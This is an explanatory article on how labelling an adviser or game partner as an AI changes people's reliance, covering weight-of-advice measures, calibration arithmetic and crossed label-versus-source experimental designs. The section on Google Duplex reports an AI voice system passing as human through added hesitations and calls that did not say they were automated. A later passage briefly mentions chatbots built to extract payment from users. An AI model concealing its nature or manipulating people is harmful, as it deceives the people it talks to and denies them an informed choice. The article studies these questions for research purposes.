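# How concealing or revealing that a partner is an AI changes human reliance on its advice

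## What disclosure of an AI partner is, and why it might change reliance

Disclosure of an AI partner means telling people that the adviser, player or caller they are dealing with is an AI. It matters because people can treat identical advice differently depending on where they think it comes from. In an experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, then saw a suggestion of 163 pounds and could revise their guess. Some were told that the number was the average estimate of participants in an earlier experiment, and others that an algorithm had calculated it. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged the earlier participants' guesses. The suggestion was within a pound of the stranger's actual weight, 164 pounds. If people who read one description move further towards 163 than people who read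 the other, the quality of the advice can't explain the difference, because both groups saw the same number.

### Terms

A label is what participants are told about whether their partner is human or AI. Experimenters often make it false on purpose. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three bargained over points while the screen marked some players as AI, although humans made every decision. The label effect is the change in behaviour caused by the label when the partner's advice or moves are held fixed. A source effect is the change in behaviour when the label stays the same but the advice actually comes from someone or something else.

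Disclosure means only telling people that their partner is an AI. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) distinguish transparency about a machine's identity from transparency about how it makes decisions. A chatbot can open with "I am an AI" without explaining its reasoning.

Concealment leaves people unaware that the partner is an AI. This can happen through a false statement, such as "this is Anna from the front desk." If the machine sounds human, silence is enough, because listeners will assume it is a person. When the partner's identity is unknown, by contrast, people know that it may be a human or an AI but not which, as when a shop's chat window carries a notice that either staff or software may answer.

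Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the partner's advice, a behaviour that an observer can record. Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automated system but have no time to switch it on, and someone who distrusts an adviser may follow it anyway because nothing better is available. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor measure of reliance. Economic games usually involve no advice, so researchers instead record whether a player cooperates.

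### How the question arose

The issue gained wide public attention in May 2018, when Google announced Duplex, an automated voice system that telephones businesses on a user's behalf. In *Google Duplex*, Leviathan and Matias (2018) presented recordings of it scheduling a hair appointment and calling a restaurant, and said the businesses were real. Duplex could talk only about a few narrow tasks, but it sounded human when it did, partly because its engineers had added hesitations such as "hmm" and "uh". These sounds covered processing delays, and conversations that contained them seemed more familiar to participants in Google's user studies. The announcement was vague about disclosure. Leviathan and Matias wrote that transparency was important and that Google would experiment with the right approach over the coming months.

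Critics objected that the people who answered the phone apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, quoted in Fortune (2018), called the demonstration "horrifying" and singled out the added "ummm" and "aaah" as a means of deceiving the person on the line. Google replied within days that it was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in". But according to a report in The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Is Being Vague With Disclosure In Early Real-World Duplex Calls*, one early call opened by saying that the caller was from Google, wanted a reservation for a client and might record the conversation, without indicating that the caller was an automated system. A restaurant employee could still have assumed that the caller was a person working at Google, so the call concealed the AI by omission.

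Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues started from the example of Duplex and asked whether a machine becomes less effective when it discloses that it is one. They had participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Bots drew more cooperation than humans did, but not when participants knew they were playing with bots.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and concluded that statistical formulas outperformed human experts, who were sceptical of his conclusion. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm, and its experiments tied that choice to having seen the algorithm make mistakes. Four years later, Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from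 an algorithm, which they called algorithm appreciation.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to bet on either a statistical model or a human, and the model forecast better, whereas Logg and colleagues kept the advice identical and changed only its description. Logg and colleagues also point out that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, even though most participants who had not yet seen the model perform chose it.

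Algorithm aversion is relying less on a machine than on a human whose advice is equally good or worse. Algorithm appreciation is relying more on advice when it is labelled as a machine's than when it is labelled as a human's. Only the definition of aversion compares the quality of the advice. Aversion is therefore hard to defend when accuracy is the goal, but whether appreciation is wise depends on how good the advice was.

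Another term, the machine penalty, comes from research on games. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, use it for people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner identified as artificial. The term also fits cases where people trust such a partner less or choose someone else.

### Four routes from label to behaviour

A label can change reliance only through what the person reading it already believes or feels. Four possible explanations recur in the literature: beliefs about competence, beliefs about intentions, social motives such as guilt and fairness, and resentment at being deceived. The trust game helps to distinguish them. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which the first player can either stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the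 decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between giving both players 70 points and taking 100 points while the first player gets nothing.

The obvious reason an AI label might change reliance on advice is that it changes how competent people think the adviser is. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a framework by Jackson Lu and colleagues in which people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. On this account, an AI label should raise reliance on advice about which transactions look fraudulent and lower it in therapy, where people want to be seen as distinct from everybody else. Many older explanations for algorithm aversion also concern competence. Dietvorst and colleagues list suggestions that people think algorithms cannot learn, take in qualitative information or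 properly consider the individual case. They add that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake. For example, a driver who would dismiss their own routing mistake becomes reluctant to use a GPS again after it makes the same one.

Competence matters little in a single round of the trust game, since anyone who understands the three outcomes can play. It could matter more over many rounds. A player who thinks a machine follows a fixed script has no reason to reward it for cooperating, because the reward will not change its next move.

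**Intentions.** A competent partner can still mislead people or take everything for itself, so people also have to judge what it intends. In the trust game, if an AI label suggests a partner that only maximises its own payoff, first players should stop at 30 points. If it suggests a program built to be fair, they should pass the decision on more often than they would to a stranger. The label could also raise or lower reliance on advice. Some people may assume that software earns no commission and has no reason to flatter. Others will think of the company behind it, with good reason. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) mentions chatbots programmed to extract payment from the people they talk to. Beliefs about intentions probably matter a good deal for investment advice and hardly at all for advice on the weight of a stranger in a photograph.

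**Social motives.** The second player in the trust game already knows the first player's move and chooses between 70 points and 100. A player who takes 70 gives up 30 points out of fairness, gratitude or a wish to avoid guilt. If people do this for humans but not for machines, a difference in expectations cannot explain it. Karpus and colleagues call the greater willingness to take advantage of a cooperative machine "algorithm exploitation". They suggest that people may not think exploitation can hurt a machine, or may not see its cooperative move as a compromise between its own interest and the common one. Yasseri and colleagues describe the same asymmetry as unequal obligations, in which people expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less bound to cooperate in return. Consistent with this, the meta-analysis *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human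 interactions* (2025) finds more broadly that people attribute less agency and responsibility to artificial agents than to humans and show less moral engagement with them, a measure that includes guilt.

It is less clear how far social motives stop at machines. Yasseri and colleagues also cite experiments, dating back to the 1990s, in which people were polite to computers even though they knew they were computers. Karpus and colleagues chose to compare Japan with the United States partly because more people in Japan believe that robots can experience emotions. People who are told only that their partner is an AI also do not know whether a human stands to gain or lose. Von Schenk and colleagues reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier experiments and found that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. Their own experiment suggests that this omission matters, since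 people treated a machine more generously when they knew that its earnings went to a person.

Social motives are weaker in advice-taking. *Taking Advice* gives reluctance to reject help completely as one reason people take advice, and the paper's subtitle includes another, sharing responsibility. Ignoring software offends nobody, and software may be a poor partner to share blame with if people hold machines less responsible for outcomes. Both differences predict lower reliance on advice labeled as AI, even among people who think the AI is as good as a human adviser. But an exchange can also be easier when there is no need to save face, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues give the example of having to deliver negative feedback about a product.

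**Resentment.** People can resent concealment only after they discover it. Until then, they should treat the AI as they would treat a human who behaved the same way. Once they learn that a supposed human was an AI, they should cooperate with it or rely on it less than if it had been honestly labeled from the start. In a game, the deceived player might punish the partner even if this lowered their own payoff. A person who has taken advice might reject good recommendations along with bad ones, or refuse the next one. Some of this would be sensible inference rather than resentment, since a company that hid one fact may be hiding others. A false statement should provoke more resentment than silence, and an unknown identity should provoke very little.

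Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues observe that a machine cannot ask people for consent to pass as human in the current conversation, because asking would reveal that it is a machine, and people could not then forget it. At most, people could agree in advance to a general policy that permits concealment in certain kinds of interaction.

The routes can operate at the same time and partly cancel. An AI label on a diagnosis might increase a patient's confidence in the statistics but decrease their confidence that anyone has considered their particular case. An experiment that varies only the label measures only the combined effect. Godazgar and colleagues acknowledge that their design isolates the response to the AI label but cannot establish how much of it comes from strategic expectations and how much from the moral standing people grant an AI. The difference matters in practice because a record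 of accurate forecasts might correct a mistaken belief about competence but would not create guilt.

### Why a fall in reliance can be an improvement

The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See classify the first case as misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, and the second as disuse, which is rejecting its capabilities. Reducing people's reliance on machines would have helped on the ship but done harm in the mills.

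A made-up example shows the same thing for disclosure. Suppose that a person answers yes-or-no questions and gets 70 per cent of them right alone, but at first follows an adviser on every question. The person then learns that the adviser is an AI and, without knowing which of its answers are right, follows it only half the time. If the adviser is right on 60 per cent of questions, the person's accuracy rises from 60 to 65 per cent. If the adviser is right on 90 per cent, the person's accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent. Reliance drops by the same amount in both cases. Whether disclosure raises or lowers reliance, its effect on accuracy depends on how good the advice is compared with what the person would have done without it. A better response to the label would be to check the advice more carefully. Yasseri and colleagues describe appropriate reliance in roughly these terms, as accepting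 useful advice while keeping the ability to reject incorrect recommendations.

Games are harder to judge because there is no correct answer to score a move against. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues use cooperation as their measure of efficiency but grant that it is not always best, since it can invite exploitation. A second player who takes 100 points from a machine has made money, but whether anyone has lost by it depends on who would have received the machine's 70 points.

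People may also want disclosure for reasons other than making better decisions. In *Human bias burdens bots*, el-Showk (2019) quotes the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who asks whether a defendant should have an absolute right to know that a judge took an automated risk score into account. Mittelstadt hopes that a right to know will become the default in most situations. Someone who shares that hope can insist on disclosure while accepting that it makes some telephone bookings slower or less likely to succeed.

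## How reliance is measured and when it counts as calibrated

Researchers mostly study advice about numbers with the judge-advisor task, in which a participant (the "judge") answers the same question before and after seeing advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) used a simple version with 89 people. Participants watched a rectangle filled with blue and orange pixels and marked on a slider how much of it they thought was each colour. They then saw a bot's recommendation on a second slider and answered again, free to move towards the recommendation or ignore it. At the end of each round they saw the true proportion, so they could gradually learn how accurate they and the bot were. Not every experiment gives this feedback, which matters for research on labels because people who have seen an adviser's record have less need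 to guess its quality from a label.

It is essential to record a person's answer before they see the advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a final answer close to the advice may come from someone who changed their mind or from someone who already thought the same. But asking for a first answer makes the task less realistic, because someone who asks a chatbot before thinking about a question doesn't have one.

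### Weight of advice

The usual measure of reliance in this task is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a stranger weighs 143 pounds, sees a suggestion of 163 and settles on 153, they have moved 10 of a possible 20 pounds, so the weight they gave the suggestion is 0.5. It would be 0 if they had kept their first guess and 1 if they had adopted the suggestion. Logg and colleagues gave people the same suggestion, described as coming from either an algorithm or other people. The average weight was 0.45 when it was attributed to the algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people, a label effect of 0.15.

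*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from judge-advisor experiments. People moved their estimates 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. No other tested characteristic independently predicted the overall weight people gave to advice. An AI label also describes an adviser, so some of its effect may come from the quality people infer from it.

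The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, the weight can become very large. Someone who moves from 161 pounds to 169 after a suggestion of 163 gets a weight of 4, which would distort the average of a small group. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) offers two remedies. One is to drop every round in which the advice was less than five units from the first estimate. The other is to fit a single weight to all rounds at once by least squares, which makes each round count in proportion to the square of the gap between the advice and the first estimate, so a round with a gap of 20 units counts a hundred times as much as one with a gap of 2.

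Weights can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when people overshoot the advice or move away from it. Logg and colleagues trimmed values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, adapted the measure to multiple-choice questions by asking students how confident they were in each option. A student whose confidence in the advised answer rose from 40 to 70 per cent had covered half the remaining distance to certainty, which gives a weight of 0.5. In about 6 per cent of the 2,828 answers, confidence in the advised option fell after the advice, and Zhang counted these as zero. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, allowed weights up to 5, because people who combine advice with their own knowledge may end up more confident than the adviser. If an AI label leads some people to move away from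 the advice, trimming the weights hides this part of the label's effect, because they are counted as having ignored it.

Averages can also hide how people use advice. A mean weight of 0.3 could come from someone who moves 30 per cent of the way every time, or from someone who keeps their own answer on 70 per cent of questions and copies the adviser on the rest. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick plotted individual weights instead of averaging them and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, according to Love and colleagues. In the pixel task, each person answered often enough for Love and colleagues to analyse people separately, and the most common pattern was averaging one's own answer with the adviser's.

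A label could change whether people use advice at all, how far they shift their answers toward it once they do, or both. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people identical advice marked with an icon of a person or a computer. The icon affected how often people changed their answers, but those who used the advice used it in much the same way under either icon. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) asked students to judge how much of a news article a human had written. They found that the adviser's identity affected both whether students used the advice and how far they shifted their answers. This isn't purely a label effect, because the advice also differed, with one group seeing answers from ChatGPT and the other seeing answers from fellow students.

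### The best weight

To say whether a weight is too high or too low, one needs to know how accurate the person and the adviser are. Suppose that neither tends to guess too high or too low and that their errors are independent. Let s be the spread (standard deviation) of the person's errors and a the spread of the adviser's. If the person gives the advice a weight of w, the error in the final estimate is (1 − w) times the person's error plus w times the adviser's. The mean squared error is then

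(1 − w)²s² + w²a²

There is no term that multiplies the two errors together, because for independent errors it averages out to zero. The best weight is where the slope of this expression, −2(1 − w)s² + 2wa², equals zero:

w* = s² / (s² + a²)

If the judge and the adviser are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, the usual benchmark for advice from one randomly chosen peer. People who move only 30 per cent of the way towards the advice are acting as if a peer's errors were about one and a half times as large as their own. If the advice is the average of n people who are each as accurate as the judge, the best weight rises to n / (n + 1), or 0.9 for nine people. The advice in Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment averaged the guesses of 415 people, so the weights of 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 without it were both far too low, but the label brought people closer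 to the best weight.

Suppose a person's errors have a standard deviation of 20, so their mean squared error without advice is 400. Also suppose that learning the adviser is an AI cuts the weight they give its advice from 0.5 to 0.3.

| Spread of adviser's errors | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error at 0.5 | Error at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 80 | 125 | 205 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 200 | 200 | 232 |
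| 40 | 0.2 | 320 | 500 | 340 |

With the good adviser, whose errors have a spread of 10, disclosure raises the person's error from 125 to 205. With the poor adviser, whose errors have a spread of 40, disclosure lowers it from 500 to 340. Before disclosure, the person with the poor adviser would have done better ignoring the advice. The label effect is the same in both cases, a 0.2 drop in the weight on the advice, from 0.5 to 0.3. Because error rises equally fast on either side of the best weight, this drop reduces error whenever the best weight is below 0.4, the midpoint. For this person, the best weight is below 0.4 when the spread of the adviser's errors is more than about 24.5.

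The same arithmetic shows that two people can give advice the same average weight but differ in accuracy. With an equally accurate adviser, someone who moves 30 per cent of the way towards the advice on every question has an error of 232. Someone who copies the adviser on a random 30 per cent of questions and ignores the advice on the rest has an error of 400, no better than without advice. Each of their answers is entirely their own or entirely the adviser's, so the two sets of errors never partly cancel.

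Errors are often not independent. If a bulky coat makes the stranger in the photograph look heavier, the person and the adviser will probably both guess too high. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, gives the general formula, which physicists use to combine results from different experiments. Where ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the best weight on the advice is

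w* = (s² − ρsa) / (s² + a² − 2ρsa)

When the person's and adviser's errors are positively correlated, the best weight on advice shifts towards whichever of them is more accurate. In the example, a correlation of 0.25 raises the best weight on the good adviser from 0.8 to 0.875 and lowers the best weight on the poor one from 0.2 to 0.125. At a correlation of 0.5, the person should adopt the good adviser's number and ignore the poor adviser's. At higher correlations, the best weight rises above 1 for the good adviser and falls below 0 for the poor one, so the person should move past the good adviser's number or away from the poor adviser's. If the person and adviser are equally accurate, the best weight stays at 0.5, but averaging removes less of the error.

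Participants can't reasonably be expected to work this out. Even professional forecasters struggle to estimate correlations, and according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), methods that ignored correlations did better in large comparisons than methods that tried to use them. The simple formula is therefore usually a fair standard for people if the shared errors are modest.

Bias is easier to handle, because a² + b² replaces a² in the simple formula when the adviser's guesses are too high by b on average. An adviser with a spread of 10 who also guesses 10 too high on average should get a weight of 0.67 rather than 0.8, unless the person knows about the bias and can subtract it.

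All of this concerns average calibration. Someone who gives advice the right weight on average may still follow it most closely on the questions where it is least accurate. To detect this, researchers have to examine right and wrong advice separately, which is easier when each answer is either right or wrong.

### Yes-or-no choices

For yes-or-no questions, the closest equivalent to weight of advice is the switching rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the adviser's answer. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Published rates are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. A natural measure of over-reliance divides the number of times people followed wrong advice by the number of times the advice was wrong, while *From Trust to Appropriate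 Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives a formula that divides by all initial disagreements.

Max Schemmer and colleagues objected in 2023 that ordinary measures of over- and under-reliance mix real influence with coincidence. Someone who makes the same mistake as the adviser before seeing its answer has not been led astray by it. They proposed a pair of measures that leave out initial agreement, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out term by term:

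- Relative AI reliance covers the questions that the person first got wrong and the adviser got right. It is the share of these on which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the questions that the person first got right and the adviser got wrong. It is the share of these on which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose a person answers 100 questions and gets 60 right alone, while the adviser gets 80 right. Both are right on 50 questions and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 40, where the adviser is right on 30 and the person on 10. The table compares someone who always follows the adviser, someone who switches to the adviser's answer on a random half of the disagreements, and a selective person who switches on 20 of the 30 questions where the adviser is right and never where it is wrong.

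| | Always follows | Random half | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong advice followed | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Right advice rejected | 0% | 19% | 13% |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Final answers right | 80 | 70 | 80 |

Suppose that people always follow this adviser until they learn that it is an AI, and that their switching rate then falls to 50 per cent. If they now switch at random, they get ten fewer answers right. If they switch selectively, they get as many right as before, and they no longer give up right answers to follow the adviser. The switching rate is the same in both cases. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the selective person from one who always follows, because it is 80 for both. The selective person also appears to follow wrong advice half the time, but only because of the ten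 questions on which the person and the adviser were both wrong from the start.

Schemmer and colleagues' measures need to be read together, because anyone can score 100 per cent on relative AI reliance by always following the advice and 100 per cent on relative self-reliance by never following it. If people switch regardless of whether the advice is right, their two scores will add up to about 100 per cent. A higher total is evidence that people can tell good advice from bad.

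Experiments on explanations suggest that people can follow advice more without getting better at judging it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. This looks more like people following the AI more in general than judging its advice better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations improved overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people did not get better at rejecting wrong advice, which they overrode 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. If an adviser is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the overall score, and a label could do this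 as easily as an explanation.

In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers also measured over-reliance more often (13 experiments) than under-reliance (8). An experimenter who tests disclosure and measures only over-reliance could easily mistake a drop in reliance on all advice, including correct advice, for an improvement.

### Cooperation, beliefs and lost payoffs

In games, the basic measure is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which players cooperate. It doesn't show whether cooperating was a good idea. Researchers can assess that with belief error, the gap between what a player expects a partner to return and what the partner returns. They can also calculate efficiency loss, the payoff a player gives up by not making the best choice available, given how the partner actually behaves.

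In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, the first player can stop and take 30 points, or pass and get 70 if the second player shares and nothing otherwise. Passing therefore earns more on average if the probability of sharing is above three in seven, or about 43 per cent.

Suppose an AI partner shares 80 per cent of the time, so that passing earns 56 points on average. If the AI label lowers a player's expectation from 70 to 50 per cent, the belief error grows from 10 percentage points to 30, but a player who cares only about average earnings still passes and loses nothing. If the expectation falls to 40 per cent, the player stops and earns 26 points less on average. If the partner shares only 20 per cent of the time, passing earns 14 points on average, and a player who stops because of the label earns 16 more. The cooperation rate falls equally in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the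 label made the player better or worse off.

Belief error also helps explain a machine penalty. If players expect too little from a partner labelled AI, experience might correct them. One experiment in which people repeatedly chose their partners used belief error to track this learning. If players predict the AI's behaviour accurately and still refuse to pass, pessimism can't be the reason. They may dislike the risk or not want to cooperate with a machine.

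Efficiency loss has limits as a standard. The second player in the trust game always earns most by taking 100 points, so the measure would count sharing as a 30-point mistake. In repeated games, the best choice also depends on how the partner would have reacted to moves the player never made. Researchers can calculate these reactions for a bot that follows a known rule, but can only estimate them for a human.

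### Why trust ratings are not enough

Asking people how far they trust an adviser is much easier than collecting two answers to every question, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review included ratings of some kind alongside behavioural measures. Ratings predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Love and colleagues cite one experiment that found a strong relationship between reported trust and behaviour and others in which the two diverged. Ratings also diverged from behaviour in a 2026 study of donations.

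Even if trust ratings correlated perfectly with reliance, a rating might show how often someone followed the advice, but not whether the advice was right when they did. Raees and Papangelis note that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. A single rating at the end of an experiment is also too coarse to show whether a person accepted the adviser's good answers and rejected its bad ones.

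Trust ratings are also hard to compare across labels because "trust" may mean different things under each. People may mean that a financial adviser is honest but only that a piece of software works. If so, a score of five out of seven for each would not describe the same attitude, and a gap between the scores would not isolate the label's effect. By contrast, a shift of ten pounds towards a suggestion is the same shift whatever the label. Ratings are more useful for investigating why a label changed behaviour, for instance by having participants rate competence and honesty separately.

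*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Researchers can still measure how far people move towards advice on whether to report a colleague or forgive a relative, and whether an AI label changes that. But without a correct answer there is no error to minimise, so neither behavioural measures nor trust ratings can show how much weight people should give the advice.

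## How experiments separate the label from the partner's behaviour

If some people deal with an AI labelled as an AI and others with a human labelled as a human, any difference in reliance could come from the labels or from what the two partners did. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, made this comparison with advisers on a charitable donation. People rated the AI as more trustworthy, but it also wrote 525 words per conversation on average, against 64.5 for the human advisers. They may have trusted it more because it was an AI or because it wrote more.

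Finding no difference is just as ambiguous. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier study in which honestly labelled AI and human replies made people feel equally heard because two effects cancelled out. AI replies were generally more supportive, but people felt less heard when they believed that an AI had replied.

### The crossed design

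A crossed design varies the true source and the label separately, so some people get AI advice labelled as human and others get human advice labelled as AI. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used one for partners in a prisoner's dilemma, and Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, used one for answers to health questions. Suppose that such an experiment records the share of people who follow a piece of advice, with these made-up results:

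| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human wrote the advice | 50% | 44% |
| AI wrote the advice | 66% | 50% |

The label effect is the difference across a row. With the AI label, the human's advice scores 6 points lower and the AI's advice 16 points lower, an average of 11. The source effect is the difference down a column. The AI's advice scores 16 points higher than the human's when both carry the human label and 6 points higher when both carry the AI label, which also averages 11. The interaction is the 10-point difference between the two label effects, with the AI label lowering the score more when an AI wrote the advice. This could happen if fluent writing impresses people until they learn that software produced it.

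An experiment with honest labels has only the top-left and bottom-right cells. Both are 50 per cent, so it would show no difference. The difference between these cells always equals the average label effect plus the average source effect, here −11 + 11, and more data from the same two cells can't separate the two effects.

For a company that already uses an AI and is deciding whether to say so, the relevant figure is the 16-point drop in reliance in the bottom row. The average of 11 would understate that drop, and an experiment that used only human advice would put it at 6. Interactions are hard to detect, however. With 100 people in each cell, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 5 points for the average label effect but 10 for the interaction, so an interaction of 10 points could easily be chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

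Sun and colleagues surveyed 142 people and found that they trusted GPT-4's answers more than health professionals' answers. However, participants also trusted an answer more when it was labelled as a professional's, regardless of who had written it. The researchers had GPT-4 write answers about as long as the professionals'. This removes the difference in length that complicates Maier and colleagues' comparison, but also part of what distinguishes AI advice in practice.

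The partner's behaviour is harder to hold fixed when the partner responds to the participant. Someone who thinks they are chatting with an AI may ask blunter questions and so get different advice. A bot that retaliates will defect more often against players who defect because of its label. The experimenter can fix the bot's rule but not its moves, so the label effect over a whole conversation or repeated game includes the partner's reactions. Only decisions that people make before the partner reacts to them avoid this problem.

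### Designs with fewer conditions

Experiments that give everyone identical advice under different labels use a single row of the table, so they measure the label's effect only for that row's source. Vodrahalli and colleagues based their advice on the average answers of 25 to 50 earlier participants, so even the advice labelled AI came from people, as in the top row. If the label's effect depends on the source, their result may not apply to advice with the length and tone of a chatbot's.

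An unknown-identity condition can instead estimate the source effect, because participants aren't told whether their partner is an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them by text with "an advisor". In one experiment, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and had to argue for an assigned answer. GPT-5 succeeded in 83 per cent of discussions and the human advisors in 65 per cent.

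The 18-point difference may include an effect of people's own guesses about whether their adviser was an AI, as well as the effect of the source itself, because those guesses differed between the two groups. Afterwards, 94 per cent of those who had talked to GPT-5 correctly said that it was an AI, perhaps because its messages were about four times as long as a human's. Of those who had talked to a human, 53 per cent also thought that their adviser was an AI.

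Adding an unlabelled condition can also show whether a label raises or lowers trust. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people trusted a commenter labelled as human more than one with no label, so at least part of the gap between the human and AI labels came from the human label raising trust rather than the AI label lowering it.

In games, an experimenter can ask each participant for one decision per possible partner. The first player in a trust game might say what they would do with a human, with an AI and with a partner who could be either. The experimenter then assigns one of these partners, and only the matching decision counts. Every description of a partner is true. Players decide before they see a move, so the partner's real behaviour can't influence them. The difference between a player's decisions is therefore an effect of the label, which includes how the player expects each partner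 to behave. The method doesn't suit conversations, where people have nothing to respond to until the adviser says something.

### What goes wrong

Asking the same person about both partners can exaggerate the contrast, because some players will guess that the experimenter expects them to treat the AI differently and will do so. Others may give matching answers to appear consistent. Sun and colleagues gave each person in their survey text from only one true source, to prevent direct comparisons between humans and AI, but showed everyone both labels. Participants could see the labels but not the true source, so they could still make the more noticeable comparison. Researchers can reduce the problem by presenting the labels one at a time in random order and checking whether people's first responses show the same difference.

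Many economists refuse to deceive participants, because people who have been misled once may stop believing the instructions in later experiments. This rules out both cells with false labels, including AI advice labelled as human, which is the most direct test of concealment. Sometimes a researcher can find two true descriptions of the same advice, as Logg and colleagues did in their photograph experiment. A researcher can also draw partners from two pools, one 90 per cent human and the other 90 per cent AI, and tell participants truthfully which pool theirs came from. If reliance changes in proportion to the stated probability, comparing the participants from each pool who were paired with an AI gives 80 per cent of the full label effect.

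Psychologists more often deceive participants and explain the deception afterwards. Jones and colleagues warned participants in the consent form that the study would involve some deception, which may have made them more likely to suspect that their human advisers were machines.

Participants may not believe a false label. In *An Empirical Study Exploring Difference in Trust*, Elson, Derrick and Merino told 48 students that they would work on survival problems with a human expert, who was really a chatbot. Some students worked this out from its quick replies and unnatural tone. Those who still thought it was human reported more trust, but the label can't explain this difference because all the students had received the same one. Students also took expert knowledge as a sign that the partner was human, so good advice may have produced both the trust and the belief that the partner was human.

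People may also not fully believe a label. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, readers rated AI-written replies that were labelled as human. The more they suspected that an AI had edited a reply, the less empathetic they found it. People can doubt true labels too. Maier and colleagues promised participants that there was no deception, yet 36 per cent of those with a human adviser did not believe that the adviser was human.

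When participants don't believe the label, its effect usually looks smaller than it is. In the invented example, suppose that a quarter of the people who get AI advice labelled as human realise it comes from an AI and respond as they would if it were labelled that way. The share of this group who follow the advice falls from 66 to 62 per cent, and the measured label effect shrinks from −16 to −12 percentage points. Disbelief probably also distorts the measured interaction between the label and the actual partner, because people are likely to doubt a human label more when the advice comes from an AI than when it comes from a human.

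A common remedy is to drop participants who got the label wrong. *Label Over Logic?* repeated its analysis with only the 415 of about 500 participants who correctly identified their label, and its results for trust did not change. But someone can remember a label without believing it. Dropping disbelievers also undoes the random assignment, because it removes suspicious people mainly from the human-label group and leaves them in the AI-label group.

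A safer method is to keep all participants and divide the measured effect of the label by the difference in belief between the two groups. If 75 per cent of people given the human label believe that their partner is human, and nobody given the AI label does, a measured effect of −12 gives an estimated effect of belief of −12 / 0.75 = −16. This works only if the label affects behaviour solely through that belief. It would fail if people who did not believe the human label resented the lie and followed the advice less than they would have if the partner had been labelled as an AI.

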